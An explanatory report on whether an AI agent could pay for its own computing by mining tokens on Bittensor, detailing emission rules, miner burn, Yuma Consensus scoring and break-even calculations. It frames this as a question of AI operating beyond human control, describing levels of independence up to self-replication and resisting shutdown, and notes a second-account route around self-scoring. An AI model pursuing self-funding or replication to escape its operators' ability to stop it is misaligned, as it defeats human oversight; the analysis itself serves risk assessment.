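# Whether an AI agent could pay for its own computing by earning tokens on networks such as Bittensor

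## How token-paying networks work, and what self-funding would require

An incentive network is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token for machine-learning work, such as training a language model or answering queries to one. The blockchain is a shared public ledger, and the token is a unit on it that its owner can hold, send or sell. Bittensor is the incentive network with the best-documented rules. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) described it as the largest project in decentralized AI by market value. Its main token, TAO, traded at about $345 in March 2026, which valued the circulating supply at about $3.4 billion (*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, 2026).

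The ledger identifies participants by cryptographic keys, not names. A network that pays strangers for computing is therefore a possible source of income for an AI agent, meaning a language model inside software that lets it plan, run programs and use online services over many steps. An agent costs money for as long as it runs, and the person or company that currently pays can stop it by ceasing to pay. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent able to earn and spend money by itself would no longer depend on its operator for funding, and could keep running after the operator lost interest or disappeared. Judging how far an AI system could operate outside human control therefore requires knowing whether it could support itself from a source of income that is open to anyone.

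### The parts of Bittensor

Bittensor participants do the machine-learning work off the blockchain, on computers they own or rent. According to *The network*, a page of the project's documentation, the blockchain adds a block of new records every 12 seconds, keeps the list of participants, combines the scores that some participants give to others, and creates new tokens for those who scored well.

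Participants work in subnets, which are separate markets, each with its own task, scoring rules and token. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, with tasks that included language modelling, image generation, protein folding and data scraping. A subnet's owner registers it and publishes the code that defines the task. Miners perform the task. The term comes from Bitcoin, but a Bittensor miner's work may be running a chatbot. Validators earn tokens by testing and scoring the miners. By default, miners and validators share 256 slots, which the documentation calls UIDs. Once every slot is full, a newcomer generally replaces the participant that earns least.

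A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have committed. The backers, called stakers, receive a portion of the validator's earnings without having to do any work. Stake can be held in TAO or in alpha, a token that each subnet has its own version of and that isn't interchangeable between subnets. Alpha and TAO trade against each other in the subnet's liquidity pool, a reserve of both tokens whose ratio sets the price. Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets* gives the example of a pool with 1,000 TAO and 16,000 alpha, where one alpha costs 1,000 / 16,000 = 0.0625 TAO, or about $22 at the TAO price of March 2026. (Current pools also apply weights to the two reserves, which shift the figure slightly.) Selling alpha into the pool lowers its price, so a miner gets less for each token as it sells more of its pay.

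Bittensor creates new tokens, known as emission, on a schedule. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain creates half a TAO per block, about 3,600 a day. The rate was one TAO per block until the first halving in December 2025. It halves again each time the total issued passes a set threshold, and the next threshold is 15.75 million TAO. The new TAO goes into the subnets' pools, while miners are paid in alpha, the subnets' own tokens. Each subnet creates alpha on its own schedule and pays it out once per tempo, an interval of 360 blocks (about 72 minutes) by default. Lui and Sun, whose data end in February 2025, describe miners who earn TAO directly, but their description is out of date because an upgrade that month introduced the subnet tokens.

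By default, miners get 41 percent of the alpha, validators and their stakers get 41 percent, and the subnet's owner gets 18 percent. The owner can change this split but cannot reduce the miners' share below 33 percent. Miners may still not receive their full share, because the chain withholds any part of it that validators assign to the owner's keys. The withheld fraction is called the miner burn.

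For now, a small group can rewrite all of these rules, so an agent living on income from Bittensor would depend on that group somewhat as an employee depends on an employer. *Token Transparency*, a disclosure page from the crypto news and data company Blockworks, reports that the Rao Foundation runs the computers that write the blocks. Any two of the three key holders, all employees of the related Opentensor Foundation, can upgrade the chain's software without a vote by token holders. In June 2026, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves published a plan to decentralize the protocol fully by about December 2027.

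### How a request becomes a payment

Suppose a person types a question into a chat application that runs on an inference subnet, where miners run trained models to produce answers. The application often belongs to a validator. *Understanding Subnets* explains that many validators take on the role to build products on the miners' services. The validator forwards the question to a miner, whose machine runs the model, and the answer returns through the validator. Bittensor's *Mining* says that all miners' traffic comes through validators and that miners have no reason to serve anyone else.

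On Chutes, one of Bittensor's inference subnets, each request a miner serves counts toward the miner's score instead of being billed separately. As of May 2026, Chutes' *Scoring Metrics and Weights* bases 55 percent of the score on the computing work performed, 25 percent on the number of jobs completed, 15 percent on how many different applications the miner keeps running at once, and 5 percent on a fourth measure. In December 2025, Chutes' instructions for miners gave the scoring period as seven days and advised miners to be patient.

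Validators send their scores to the chain. At the end of the tempo, a rule called Yuma Consensus combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake, and sets each miner's incentive share. This share is the fraction of the subnet's miner pay that goes to that miner. The pay arrives as alpha staked in the miner's account. To turn it into money, the miner must swap the alpha for TAO in the pool and then sell the TAO on an exchange. The whole payment goes to whoever holds the slot when the tempo ends, so a miner that loses its slot ten minutes earlier gets nothing for the hour it has just worked.

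Bittensor's *Weights* notes that only relative scores matter, so twice the score brings roughly twice the pay. This differs from a price per request, because if every miner on a subnet served twice as many requests, each would do twice the work for the same alpha. Customers usually affect a miner's income only through its score and the price traders will pay for the subnet's token, though some subnets also offer outside income. Miners on Subnet 14, for example, earn Bitcoin alongside their alpha.

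A Bitcoin miner proves its work by solving a cryptographic puzzle, with a solution that any computer can check. On Bittensor, other participants judge the work, which is why *HadAgent* (2026), a proposal for a different AI blockchain, calls Bittensor's consensus "fundamentally subjective".

### The loop an agent would have to close

For an agent to live on this income, money would have to travel in a circle:

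starting money → rented machines → served requests → validators' scores → alpha → TAO → spendable money → the next day's machines

An agent with no money needs somebody to provide a starting sum, because the costs of mining come before the earnings. A miner pays a nonrefundable registration fee, rents hardware, and then waits for validators to notice it. *Mining* warns that a new miner can stay at zero for a while. A seven-day tally like the one Chutes uses lengthens the wait. If a miner supplies a constant amount of computing from its first hour and its pay rises in step with the tally, it collects only about half of a full week's pay in its first week. Even a miner that would break even at its full score therefore ends that week about three and a half days of costs behind, not counting the registration fee.

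The agent also has to exchange its tokens for computing. Qu and colleagues regard cryptographic wallets as essential for this because whoever holds the keys controls the money, whereas a bank would ask for a legal identity, which an agent does not have. They point to services such as OpenRouter that already accept cryptocurrency for model queries, and to cloud providers that have begun to accept it. An agent using these providers can skip converting its tokens to ordinary currency, but a given provider may not take TAO, and the one with the cheapest suitable machines may not take any cryptocurrency.

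An agent that mines must pay for the machines that serve customers, as any human miner does. It must also pay for its own reasoning, that is, the model calls it uses to choose a subnet, read error logs, notice that its score has dropped and decide when to sell. The two jobs often use different models on different hardware. An agent might serve customers a small open model while using an expensive commercial one for its own reasoning.

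The cost of the agent's own reasoning varies widely. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports operating costs of about one dollar per hour in some configurations, and they note that other agent systems use far more. At that rate, an agent that reasons around the clock spends $24 a day, or about 0.07 TAO at the March 2026 price. It could spend less by reasoning only when something breaks, since the Chutes instructions describe a setup in which ordinary scripts do most of the daily work. The agent's reasoning earns nothing by itself, because validators score the answers that the miner serves and would give an identical miner run by a human the same score. The agent does save its mining business the cost of a human operator, so its reasoning is worth paying for only if it costs less than the operator would or if the agent runs the business better.

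### The break-even condition and four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality. Over some period, such as a day or a week, an agent funds itself if its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; C_{\text{inference}} + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{servers}} + C_{\text{fees}} + C_{\text{failures}}$$

The left side is the expected value of the revenue R. The costs on the right are, in order, inference (running models), outside tools and paid interfaces, cloud servers and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. The formula covers any kind of paid work and does not separate a mining agent's two bills. Inference can include both a graphics card that serves customers and a model call the agent uses to plan its week. The formula also has no separate term for the registration fee, which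 a miner pays again each time it loses its slot and returns.

A subtler weakness is that the inequality only has to hold on average. An agent can satisfy it and still go bankrupt in a bad week, because it has no sponsor to cover its losses until income recovers. Qu and colleagues mention reserves against such variation, and for a miner paid in a volatile token, the size of the reserve may matter as much as the average.

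Crossing the break-even line takes an agent from the first to the second of the four levels by which Qu and colleagues rank independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and covers its costs from revenue | The host shuts down the machine or closes the account, whatever the balance |
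| 3. Replication-persistent | Buys new servers and restarts itself there with its keys and memory | Others take copies down faster than the agent makes new ones |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single party can stop it alone |

Whether mining income could support an agent is a Level 2 question, but the levels overlap somewhat in practice. Qu and colleagues place adaptation at the top, in Level 4. Yet when a Bittensor subnet publishes new scoring code, a miner has to adapt just to keep its income, so lasting at Level 2 already requires some of the skill that defines Level 4.

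In the April 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. They drop their claim from a month earlier that two benchmarks showed agents could cover their running costs on a range of tasks. They still reject the view that self-funding is too difficult to happen at all, arguing that profit in one narrow field, or in some periods only, would be enough. That argument suits freelance work better than mining. A freelancer can stop working for a bad month, but a miner that switches off its machines stops earning, falls to the bottom of the ranking on a full subnet, and has to pay for registration again when it returns.

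### Why a wallet is not independence

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at universities and blockchain companies, lists among the field's misconceptions the idea that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive by itself. Promoters of crypto payments for agents often make this claim. The survey distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. The first is the ability to act on perception and experience without a fixed script, which modern agents have to a considerable degree. The second is resistance to tampering and shutdown, which agents mostly lack because administrators can switch off the servers they run on. A wallet adds to neither kind of autonomy; it lets the agent transact without a human approving each step, which conventional payment systems can also do.

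The objection is correct, but it weakens the case for a self-funding agent less than it may first appear to. Allen and colleagues refute the claim that an agent that can pay for its computing cannot be stopped. Qu and colleagues say much the same of their own Level 2, where an agent with plenty of funds still stops running if its server does. Whether an agent can afford its computing is a separate question, since having a wallet doesn't mean having enough money in it. Allen and colleagues do grant that blockchain payments have one real advantage, because the system treats an agent's transactions like anyone else's and resists attempts to block them. For a miner, this means that no bank can freeze its earnings, but it doesn't affect whether those earnings are high enough.

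### Three tests for a self-funding miner

An agent is self-funding if it covers all its running costs from earned income over a sustained period, with no human sponsor adding money. A claim that a mining agent is self-funding has to pass three tests.

1. The mining covers its own costs: machines, registration, fees and losses on the sale of tokens.
2. The surplus also covers the agent's reasoning and whatever else keeps the agent itself running.
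3. This lasts without a sponsor, through changes in token prices, scoring rules and competition.

A claim can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Write M for the money that all of a subnet's miners together could realize from their pay in a day, after the miner burn and the cost of selling, and s for one miner's incentive share. The miner's revenue is then s × M, and the break-even share, at which income equals all costs, is

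$$s^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{mining}} + C_{\text{agent}}}{M}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a subnet's miners together realize $10,000 a day, and that an agent spends $150 a day on mining and $50 on running itself. The agent would need 1.5 percent of the miners' pay to cover its mining costs and 2 percent to cover both. With 200 miners, the average share is 0.5 percent, so the agent would have to earn four times the average to cover all its costs.

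The third test is the hardest to check from outside, because a sponsor can help in ways that don't appear in the wallet's records. A person may have provided the starting money, opened the exchange account in their own name, prepaid a month of servers or repaired the mining software. Any of these can make a business that loses money appear to cover its costs.

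## Working out how much a subnet pays its miners

An agent's break-even share depends on M, the total money a subnet's miners can get for their tokens in a day. Public rules and two market prices determine most of M, so an outsider can estimate it without seeing miners' accounts. Miners receive alpha, the subnet's own token, so the estimate starts from the subnet's alpha schedule rather than Bittensor's daily TAO emission.

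### From blocks to dollars

According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, a subnet creates up to 1 alpha per block for its participants. It can also create up to 1 more per block for its pool, but participants don't receive that. A block takes 12 seconds, so at the full rate participants get 7,200 alpha a day. Under the default split, 41 percent of this, or 2,952 alpha, goes to miners. That amount doesn't depend on how many customers the subnet has. Rich and poor subnets differ almost entirely in what their alpha is worth and how much of it reaches the miners.

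Take a subnet whose alpha trades at 0.05 TAO when one TAO costs $250:

2,952 alpha × 0.05 TAO × $250 = $36,900 a day

With every term that can change written out, the calculation is

$$M_0 = 7{,}200 \times a \times m \times (1 - b) \times p \times P$$

Here a is the alpha created per block for participants, m is the miners' fraction of it, b is the miner burn, p is the price of alpha in TAO, and P is the price of TAO in dollars. In the example, a = 1, m = 0.41 and b = 0. The result is somewhat higher than M because the formula applies the current price to every token and leaves out the cost of selling. An agent that spends a total of $200 a day on mining and on running itself would need an incentive share of about 0.54 percent to break even on this subnet, before selling costs.

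The $250 price is from late October 2026, when CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reported TAO trading between $245 and $255. It is probably too high for December. TAO fell 10.9 percent in one day in mid-November, which *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributed largely to money leaving the whole crypto market. Bitcoin then finished November down 23.1 percent, its worst month since June 2022, according to The Block's *Bitcoin could trade between $60,000 and $90,000 in 2027, CoinShares says* (2026). The miners in the example earn 147.6 TAO a day whatever the price, so they would share $29,520 a day at $200 per TAO, compared with about $50,900 at the March 2026 price of $345.

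The example's alpha price is more doubtful than its TAO price, because 0.05 TAO is high for a subnet. In a snapshot from summer 2026, *Emissions* put the sum of all subnets' smoothed prices at 1.30 TAO, an average of about 0.010 TAO across 128 subnets. A subnet at that average would pay its miners roughly $7,500 a day, a fifth of the amount in the example. Most subnets are below the average. Figures in Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) show 94 of 126 subnets under a line close to it, while the eight most valuable accounted for 32.8 percent of the total, or around 0.053 TAO each. The example therefore describes one of the best-paying subnets on the network. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*, a 2026 report for the crypto trading firm FalconX, reports that no subnet had recently held a price above 0.10 TAO for long, although some had passed 0.40 TAO in April 2025.

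The miners' 41 percent share also has to be checked for each subnet, because owners can change the split. Release 481 of October 2026, described in Bittensor's *Releases*, lets them do so once a week, taking up to 33 percent for themselves and giving validators up to 50 percent. The release did not change any subnet's payouts by itself. An owner who then cut the miners' share to the 33 percent minimum would reduce the example's pool from $36,900 to $29,700, even if the price stayed the same. Release 487, still upcoming in mid-November, adds settings to burn or recycle part of the alpha directly.

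### What the TAO emission does for miners

Miners receive none of the new TAO directly, but it affects the value of their alpha. Each block, the chain divides 0.5 TAO among the subnets and adds each subnet's share to its pool, normally with enough new alpha to keep the price unchanged. The amount of alpha it can add is capped, and the cap falls as the subnet gets older and more of its alpha has been issued. When the cap leaves some TAO unmatched, the chain uses that TAO to buy alpha from the pool.

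*Emissions* shows how this worked for Targon, one of the larger subnets, in the summer of 2026. Targon's alpha was priced at 0.0566 TAO, and its share was 0.0377 TAO per block. Pairing all of that TAO would have taken 0.666 alpha, but the cap allowed only 0.1414, enough to pair with 0.0080 TAO. The other 0.0297 TAO per block went to buying alpha.

Over a day those purchases come to about 214 TAO. Targon's miners were earning 2,952 alpha a day, worth about 167 TAO, so the chain could in principle have bought all of it. But validators, stakers and the owner, who received the other 59 percent of the alpha, could also sell, and the whole day's payout was worth about 408 TAO. A subnet's share of the TAO emission therefore supports the price of its alpha and isn't a fund for paying miners.

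If Bittensor disables a subnet's TAO emission, the protocol adds no new TAO to the subnet's pool, but participants go on accruing alpha at the usual rate. Miners there would still collect their 2,952 alpha tokens a day and could sell them in that pool. Miners may therefore still be earning alpha on a subnet that is said to have "lost its emission", and may be earning none on a subnet with a large TAO emission.

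### Two kinds of halving

The TAO halving of 15 December 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*) did not change miners' alpha pay. Gaspar's report explains that a TAO halving cuts only the TAO and alpha that go into the pools. The value of *a* in the formula for the miners' pool therefore stays at 1.

A TAO halving also has indirect effects on miners' income. Pools grow more slowly afterward, and the chain has less TAO with which to buy alpha, both of which hurt miners who sell. But fewer new TAO could also raise TAO's price, as Sami Kassab argued to Weiss. Kassab runs a hedge fund devoted to Bittensor, so he has an interest in the matter. TAO cost $272 on the day of the halving, $345 in March and $250 in late October. Too much else moved crypto prices in those months to isolate the halving's effect, but these prices don't support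 a forecast that counts on a lasting rise. Weiss gives late 2029 as the projected date of the next halving.

An alpha halving is different because it cuts the miners' tokens directly. Each subnet's alpha has its own limit of 21 million and follows the same issuance curve as TAO. When a subnet has issued 10.5 million alpha, the amount it creates for participants falls from 1 to 0.5 per block, and its miners' daily pay falls from 2,952 to 1,476 alpha. The example's pool would drop to $18,450 unless the price of alpha rose to compensate, while the miners' machines would cost the same as before.

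Gaspar expects the first alpha halvings as early as 2027, on some of the oldest subnets. Each subnet halves at its own time, which can be estimated from how much alpha it has issued and how fast it creates more. Targon had issued 5.91 million alpha in the summer snapshot and was creating about 1.14 per block, including the alpha for its pool. It needed another 4.59 million to reach its halving, which would take about 4 million blocks, or some 560 days. Additions to the pool shrink as the subnet ages, so it would take slightly longer, putting the halving in early 2028. By the same arithmetic, a subnet would have needed to issue roughly 6.4 million alpha by August 2026 to reach its halving before the end of 2027.

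A TAO halving delays the alpha halvings, because smaller additions to the pools mean that less alpha is created. Recycling also delays them, because the chain subtracts recycled tokens from the issued total so that it can issue them again. Even with these delays, an agent planning to support itself by mining for several years faces a scheduled cut in its token pay on any given subnet.

### How the rule for dividing TAO among subnets has changed

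The chain's rule for dividing the TAO emission among subnets has changed several times since early 2025, so a subnet's emission figure is of little use unless you know which rule produced it.

| In force from | What determined a subnet's portion of the TAO |
|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Votes by the 64 largest validators |
| February 2025 | The price of the subnet's token |
| November 2025 | Net flow of TAO into the subnet ("Taoflow") |
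| June 2026 | Price again, reduced for the subnet's age and for miner burn |
| July 2026 | Price and miner burn, with no reduction for age; then the emission gate as well |

Under the oldest rule, the 64 largest validators scored subnets much as validators now score miners. Bittensor's older documentation calls this system the root network. Votes were weighted by stake, so in practice a far smaller group decided where the TAO went, as Gaspar notes. These validators also had to judge every subnet, which became harder with each new one. In February 2025, an upgrade called dynamic TAO (dTAO) introduced subnet tokens and let traders decide instead. A subnet received more TAO when people bid up its token.

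Price can reflect purchases made long ago, so a subnet that was once popular could keep a high price, and a large emission, while its backers were steadily leaving. Taoflow instead based emission on the TAO that people staked in a subnet minus the TAO they took out, smoothed over about 87 days. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* explains that a subnet with zero or negative net flow got no emission. The rule made it easier for a new subnet with a low price to compete.

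It also rewarded anyone who could artificially create a flow. Several of the largest subnets, including Chutes, spent all or most of their revenue buying their own tokens. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes another method, open to someone who owned several subnets. The owner bought one subnet's token, collected the extra emission, sold the token, and moved the money to the next subnet. By the time the money returned to the first subnet, the earlier sale had little effect on the moving average. Bittensor adjusted the flow formula in the spring of 2026 and dropped it in June. When a subnet's portion depends on price instead, a purchase and an equal sale change it by equal and opposite amounts whenever they happen, so the cycle gains nothing.

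The June rule still gave older subnets less TAO than younger ones at the same price. Release 431 removed that reduction in July, as Arbos (2026) explains in *The V431 Upgrade*.

### The current formula and the emission gate

Release 440, also in July 2026, added the emission gate, which leaves popular subnets' emission almost unchanged, cuts unpopular subnets' emission to nearly nothing and redistributes the difference. Bittensor said it added the gate because subnets nobody used still collected a share of every block's emission. That income made even idle subnets worth owning, which had pushed the price of a slot for a new subnet to about 1,300 TAO.

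Published accounts disagree about which parts of the formula apply. Both the miner-burn factor and the gate are in force, according to the records of Taostats, a site that tracks the chain's data. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* confirmed the gate on the live network. The burn factor was absent from the software for a time, and Taostats' *Runtime 445 (release v445)* dates its return to 12 August 2026. Learn Bittensor's *Emission* (2026), last updated on 3 August, includes the burn factor but omits the gate. Bittensor's own *Emissions* included both in late November.

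The calculation has three steps. The first turns each subnet's smoothed price into a share of total demand, discounted for miner burn:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{p}_i\,(1 - b_i)}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j\,(1 - b_j)}$$

The second computes how much of that share passes the gate:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1 + (\theta / d_i)^3}$$

The third rescales what is left so that the portions of all subnets with emission enabled add up to 1:

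$$\text{portion}_i = \frac{d_i\, g_i}{\sum_j d_j\, g_j}$$

Multiplying by 0.5 gives the TAO that goes to the subnet in each block. The price is a moving average, so a brief burst of buying has little effect. A new subnet's average starts near zero and climbs slowly.

Before the rescaling, a subnet whose demand share equals θ, the midpoint of the gate, keeps half of that share. A subnet at twice θ keeps 8/9 (89 percent), and one at half of θ keeps 1/9 (11 percent). On Bittensor's July figures, the gate reduced the share of the TAO emission going to the 94 subnets below the line from 38.4 percent to 12.5 percent and raised the top eight's share from 32.8 percent to 52.7 percent.

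The rule for setting θ has changed. Release 440 placed it at the point where the most popular subnets, counted from the top, together held 61 percent of demand. Bittensor expected to reach that point at around the 32nd subnet, with a demand share of 0.78 percent. On 27 July, Taostats found it at the 18th, with a share of 1.34 percent. Miner burn probably explains much of the difference, because it had already cut dozens of subnets' demand to zero, leaving demand concentrated in the top subnets. *Emissions* now defines θ by default as the demand share of the 32nd subnet, which makes θ easier to predict. The chain normally recalculates θ every 360 blocks.

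Minos, a subnet near the top of the ranking, had a smoothed price of 0.0608 TAO, no miner burn and 6.6 percent of demand in the summer snapshot. Nearly all of that demand passed the gate, and rescaling raised the subnet's share to 8.7 percent, about 315 TAO a day. By the same proportions, a subnet at the example's price of 0.05 TAO would get around 257 TAO a day for its pool. Its miners would still earn 2,952 alpha, the same as on a subnet far below the line, but that lower subnet would have almost no new TAO supporting its price.

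The gate does not appear in the formula for the miners' pool. It affects M only through p, the price of alpha, and the market price already reflects the gate to the extent that traders have accounted for it. The gate becomes important when the estimate has to cover the next six months, because a subnet that falls below the line loses much of the protocol's buying when its token's price is already falling.

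### Pay that miners never receive

Even if this arithmetic is right, miners can receive nothing, because a subnet can burn their pay. On 16 April 2026, according to Taostats data in Gaspar's report, 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99 percent of their miners' pay, and only 20 were burning none. For those 67 subnets, multiplying alpha by price gave a figure at least a hundred times too high. At the example's prices, a subnet that burns 99 percent pays its miners a total of $369 a day.

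Each subnet chooses whether to burn or recycle the alpha that the chain withholds from miners, who lose the same amount either way. Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn* explains that burning, the default, destroys the alpha but leaves it in the issued total, while recycling subtracts it from that total.

Taoflow gave owners a strong reason to do this. Miners usually sell their alpha to pay their bills, and under Taoflow each sale counted as an outflow that reduced the subnet's TAO emission. Owners could limit this selling by paying miners less. The emission formula did not penalize the burn itself, so a subnet could keep receiving TAO from the network while its owner paid almost nobody to work. Gaspar asks how miners on such subnets were paid, if at all, and whether Bittensor had been overpaying for their work to begin with.

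An owner may also burn tokens for more ordinary reasons, such as limiting the dilution of existing ones. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week*, miners on Subnet 19, which sells access to blockchain data, earn only for what customers use and the rest is burned, so the burn rate there measures unused capacity. Validators can also impose a burn against the owner's wishes. Bittensor's *Code of conduct* treats coordinated burning as a way to limit the damage from fraudulent or harmful subnets. A prospective miner should want to know which of these reasons explains a high burn rate.

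Since June 2026, burning miner pay has reduced a subnet's TAO emission. In the simple version in *Miner Burn*, a subnet that withholds 30 percent of miner pay gets 70 percent of its full share. The gate can make the penalty much larger. If a subnet exactly at θ begins to burn half its miners' pay, its demand share halves and the fraction passing the gate falls from 1/2 to 1/9, so it ends up with about a ninth of its former TAO. A subnet well above θ would lose only about half from the same burn. A subnet far below θ has little TAO to lose, so the penalty gives its owner hardly any reason to start paying miners.

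The number of subnets that burn nothing has changed as the incentives would predict. A governance record collected by Alea Research (2025) listed 42 in late November 2025, just as Taoflow was starting. By April 2026 there were 20. On 27 July, after the return to prices, Taostats counted 35 subnets that burned everything and 32 that burned a part, which left 61 of 128 burning nothing. The change of rule probably contributed, but this is not proven, because some subnets also closed or changed hands over those months.

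Taostats put the average burn in July at about 43 percent, which would leave $21,000 a day in the example. But few subnets are close to the average: nearly half paid their miners in full and more than a quarter paid them nothing. An estimate therefore has to use a recent burn figure for the particular subnet. The chain recalculates the burn at every tempo, so validators can take a subnet from full pay to none in about 72 minutes, while a miner on that subnet may have paid for its machines a month in advance.

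## How validators decide what a miner is paid

Validators rate each miner's work off the chain, usually with software that the subnet's owner wrote. The chain then uses Yuma Consensus to turn their scores into each miner's incentive share. Yuma Consensus works the same way on every subnet, apart from a few settings.

*Yuma Consensus*, a page in Bittensor's technical documentation, explains why the chain needs more than a simple average of validators' scores. Validators judge the work instead of checking a proof, so a group of them could overrate its own miners, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest difference of opinion. Yuma Consensus is designed to make overrating unprofitable for any group with a minority of the stake.

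### Who may score

A validator's influence depends on its stake weight, which Bittensor's *Emissions* defines as the alpha staked with the validator on the subnet plus 0.18 times its TAO stake. The TAO stake counts on every subnet. A validator with 10,000 alpha and 50,000 TAO has a stake weight of 19,000. At each tempo, the chain by default lets the 128 participants with the highest stake weight score the others. It ignores anyone with a stake weight below 1,000 and anyone who has submitted no new scores for 5,000 blocks, or about 17 hours.

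A stake weight of 1,000 does not have to be expensive. At the average alpha price of summer 2026, about 0.010 TAO, 1,000 alpha cost around 10 TAO, or $2,500 at the TAO price of late October. A mining agent could not use that stake to score itself, because the chain discards any score that a participant gives itself, unless that participant owns the subnet. The agent could get around this rule with a second account, so protection against self-scoring depends mainly on how the chain combines the scores.

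### From scores to an incentive share

Suppose a subnet has two miners, an AI agent and a rival, and three validators, A, B and C, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the stake. A and B score the rival four times as high as the agent, while C scores the agent much higher than the rival. The chain first scales each validator's scores to add up to 1, so no validator gains influence by giving higher scores overall.

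| | Stake | Agent's score | Rival's score | Agent, after clipping | Rival, after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Validator B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Validator C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total, weighted by stake | | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

An average weighted by stake would give the agent 34 percent of the miners' pay. Yuma Consensus instead computes a consensus score for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least a fraction κ of the stake support:

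$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{\, w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa \Big\}$$

Here W_ij is validator i's score for miner j, S_i is the validator's fraction of the stake, and κ is about 0.5 by default. That value of κ makes the consensus score a median weighted by stake. Only C, with 20 percent of the stake, supports a score of 0.9 for the agent. All three validators support at least 0.2, so the agent's consensus score is 0.2. A and B, who together hold 80 percent of the stake, support 0.8 for the rival, so the rival's consensus score is 0.8.

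The chain then clips every score that exceeds the consensus, which cuts C's 0.9 for the agent to 0.2. It does not raise scores that are too low, so C's 0.1 for the rival stands. A miner's rank is the total of its clipped scores, weighted by stake, and its incentive share is its rank divided by the sum of all miners' ranks:

$$I_{\text{agent}} = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.66} \approx 23\%$$

If C had agreed with A and B, the agent would have received 20 percent, so C's favoritism raises the agent's share by only about 3 percentage points. All of that gain comes from C's low score for the rival, because clipping removes the excess from C's score for the agent.

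Clipping makes a bigger difference on a subnet with many miners. For example, validators with 80 percent of the stake might think a miner deserves 1 percent of the pay, while C, with the other 20 percent, gives that miner its entire score. A weighted average would give the miner 20.8 percent of the pay, but Yuma Consensus gives it about 1.25 percent.

The protection disappears when the friendly validator has a majority of the stake. If C had 51 percent and A and B had the other 49 percent, the consensus scores would be C's own, 0.9 for the agent and 0.1 for the rival, and the agent would receive 85 percent of the pay. Even an honest majority is not always enough. In Bittensor's simulations of a network with 512 participants, honest participants with 70 percent of the stake kept that share over time only if they also produced more than about 75 percent of the network's value.

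The same rule can leave an honest new miner unpaid. If validators with 40 percent of the stake have tested the miner and the rest have not, the highest score that half the stake supports is zero, so the chain clips the favorable scores to zero and the miner earns nothing for that tempo. Each validator's last scores remain active until it submits new ones, so a new miner has to wait until enough large validators have tested it and updated their scores. A miner that loses its slot and registers again has to wait again, because the chain ignores scores from before its latest registration.

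### What favoritism costs a validator

Clipping also reduces C's own pay. Validators earn through bonds, the chain's running record of how much of each miner's support came from each validator. To calculate a validator's bond with a miner, the chain multiplies the validator's stake by its score for that miner (clipped by default), then divides by the sum of the same product for all validators. According to Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the chain then multiplies each of the validator's bonds by that miner's incentive share and adds up the results to get the validator's share of the validators' pay.

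C has 20 percent of the bonds with the agent but only 3 percent of the bonds with the rival. Its share of the validators' pay is therefore

$$0.20 \times 0.233 + 0.03 \times 0.767 \approx 7\%$$

If C's scores had matched the others', C would have earned 20 percent of the validators' pool. The default split gives validators and miners pools of equal size, so C gives up 13 percent of the validators' pool to win the agent about 3 percent of the miners' pool. C's stakers share in the loss and can move their stake to another validator.

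The loss builds up gradually. Each tempo, 10 percent of a bond comes from the latest scores and 90 percent from the previous value, so a change in scoring takes about eight hours to have half its effect. The averaging also rewards validators who recognize a good miner before the others do, so they have a reason to test new miners. A subnet's owner can switch it to a newer bond calculation, Yuma3, which changes how pay is divided among validators but not among miners.

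### Paying for capacity

Each subnet's own code defines what its scores measure, and Yuma Consensus combines the scores regardless of what that is. On the inference subnet Chutes, computing work counts most towards the score. The scoring code multiplies computing time by a factor for the type and number of graphics cards (GPUs), then adjusts it by the median speed across miners, so a slow machine should not score higher by taking longer. Requests that fail or that users report don't count. The score also includes a measure of variety, which penalizes miners that run fewer applications than the median. Chutes also pays a bounty to the first miner to bring an application online.

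In its instructions for miners, Chutes recommends a wide range of GPUs, from cheap models such as the A10 to servers with eight H100s. An agent would therefore need enough money to rent a variety of GPUs and enough skill to run them with Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops applications across many machines. It could not earn more by registering several times, because only the best-scoring of an owner's registered miners is paid. Once the agent was established, its pay in alpha should be fairly steady because the score covers seven days, though its share would shrink whenever rivals added machines. A one-day outage would cost it about a day's pay, spread over the following week.

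Targon, which rents out GPUs, switched to a bidding system in July 2025. *Targon v6.2.1* (2025), an announcement by Manifold, the company behind the subnet, describes how miners with H200 GPUs could ask for up to $3 per GPU per hour. Targon had about $3,000 to spend in each payout interval of roughly 74 minutes, enough for around 810 GPUs at the maximum price. It paid the cheapest offers first and divided the remaining money among the rest.

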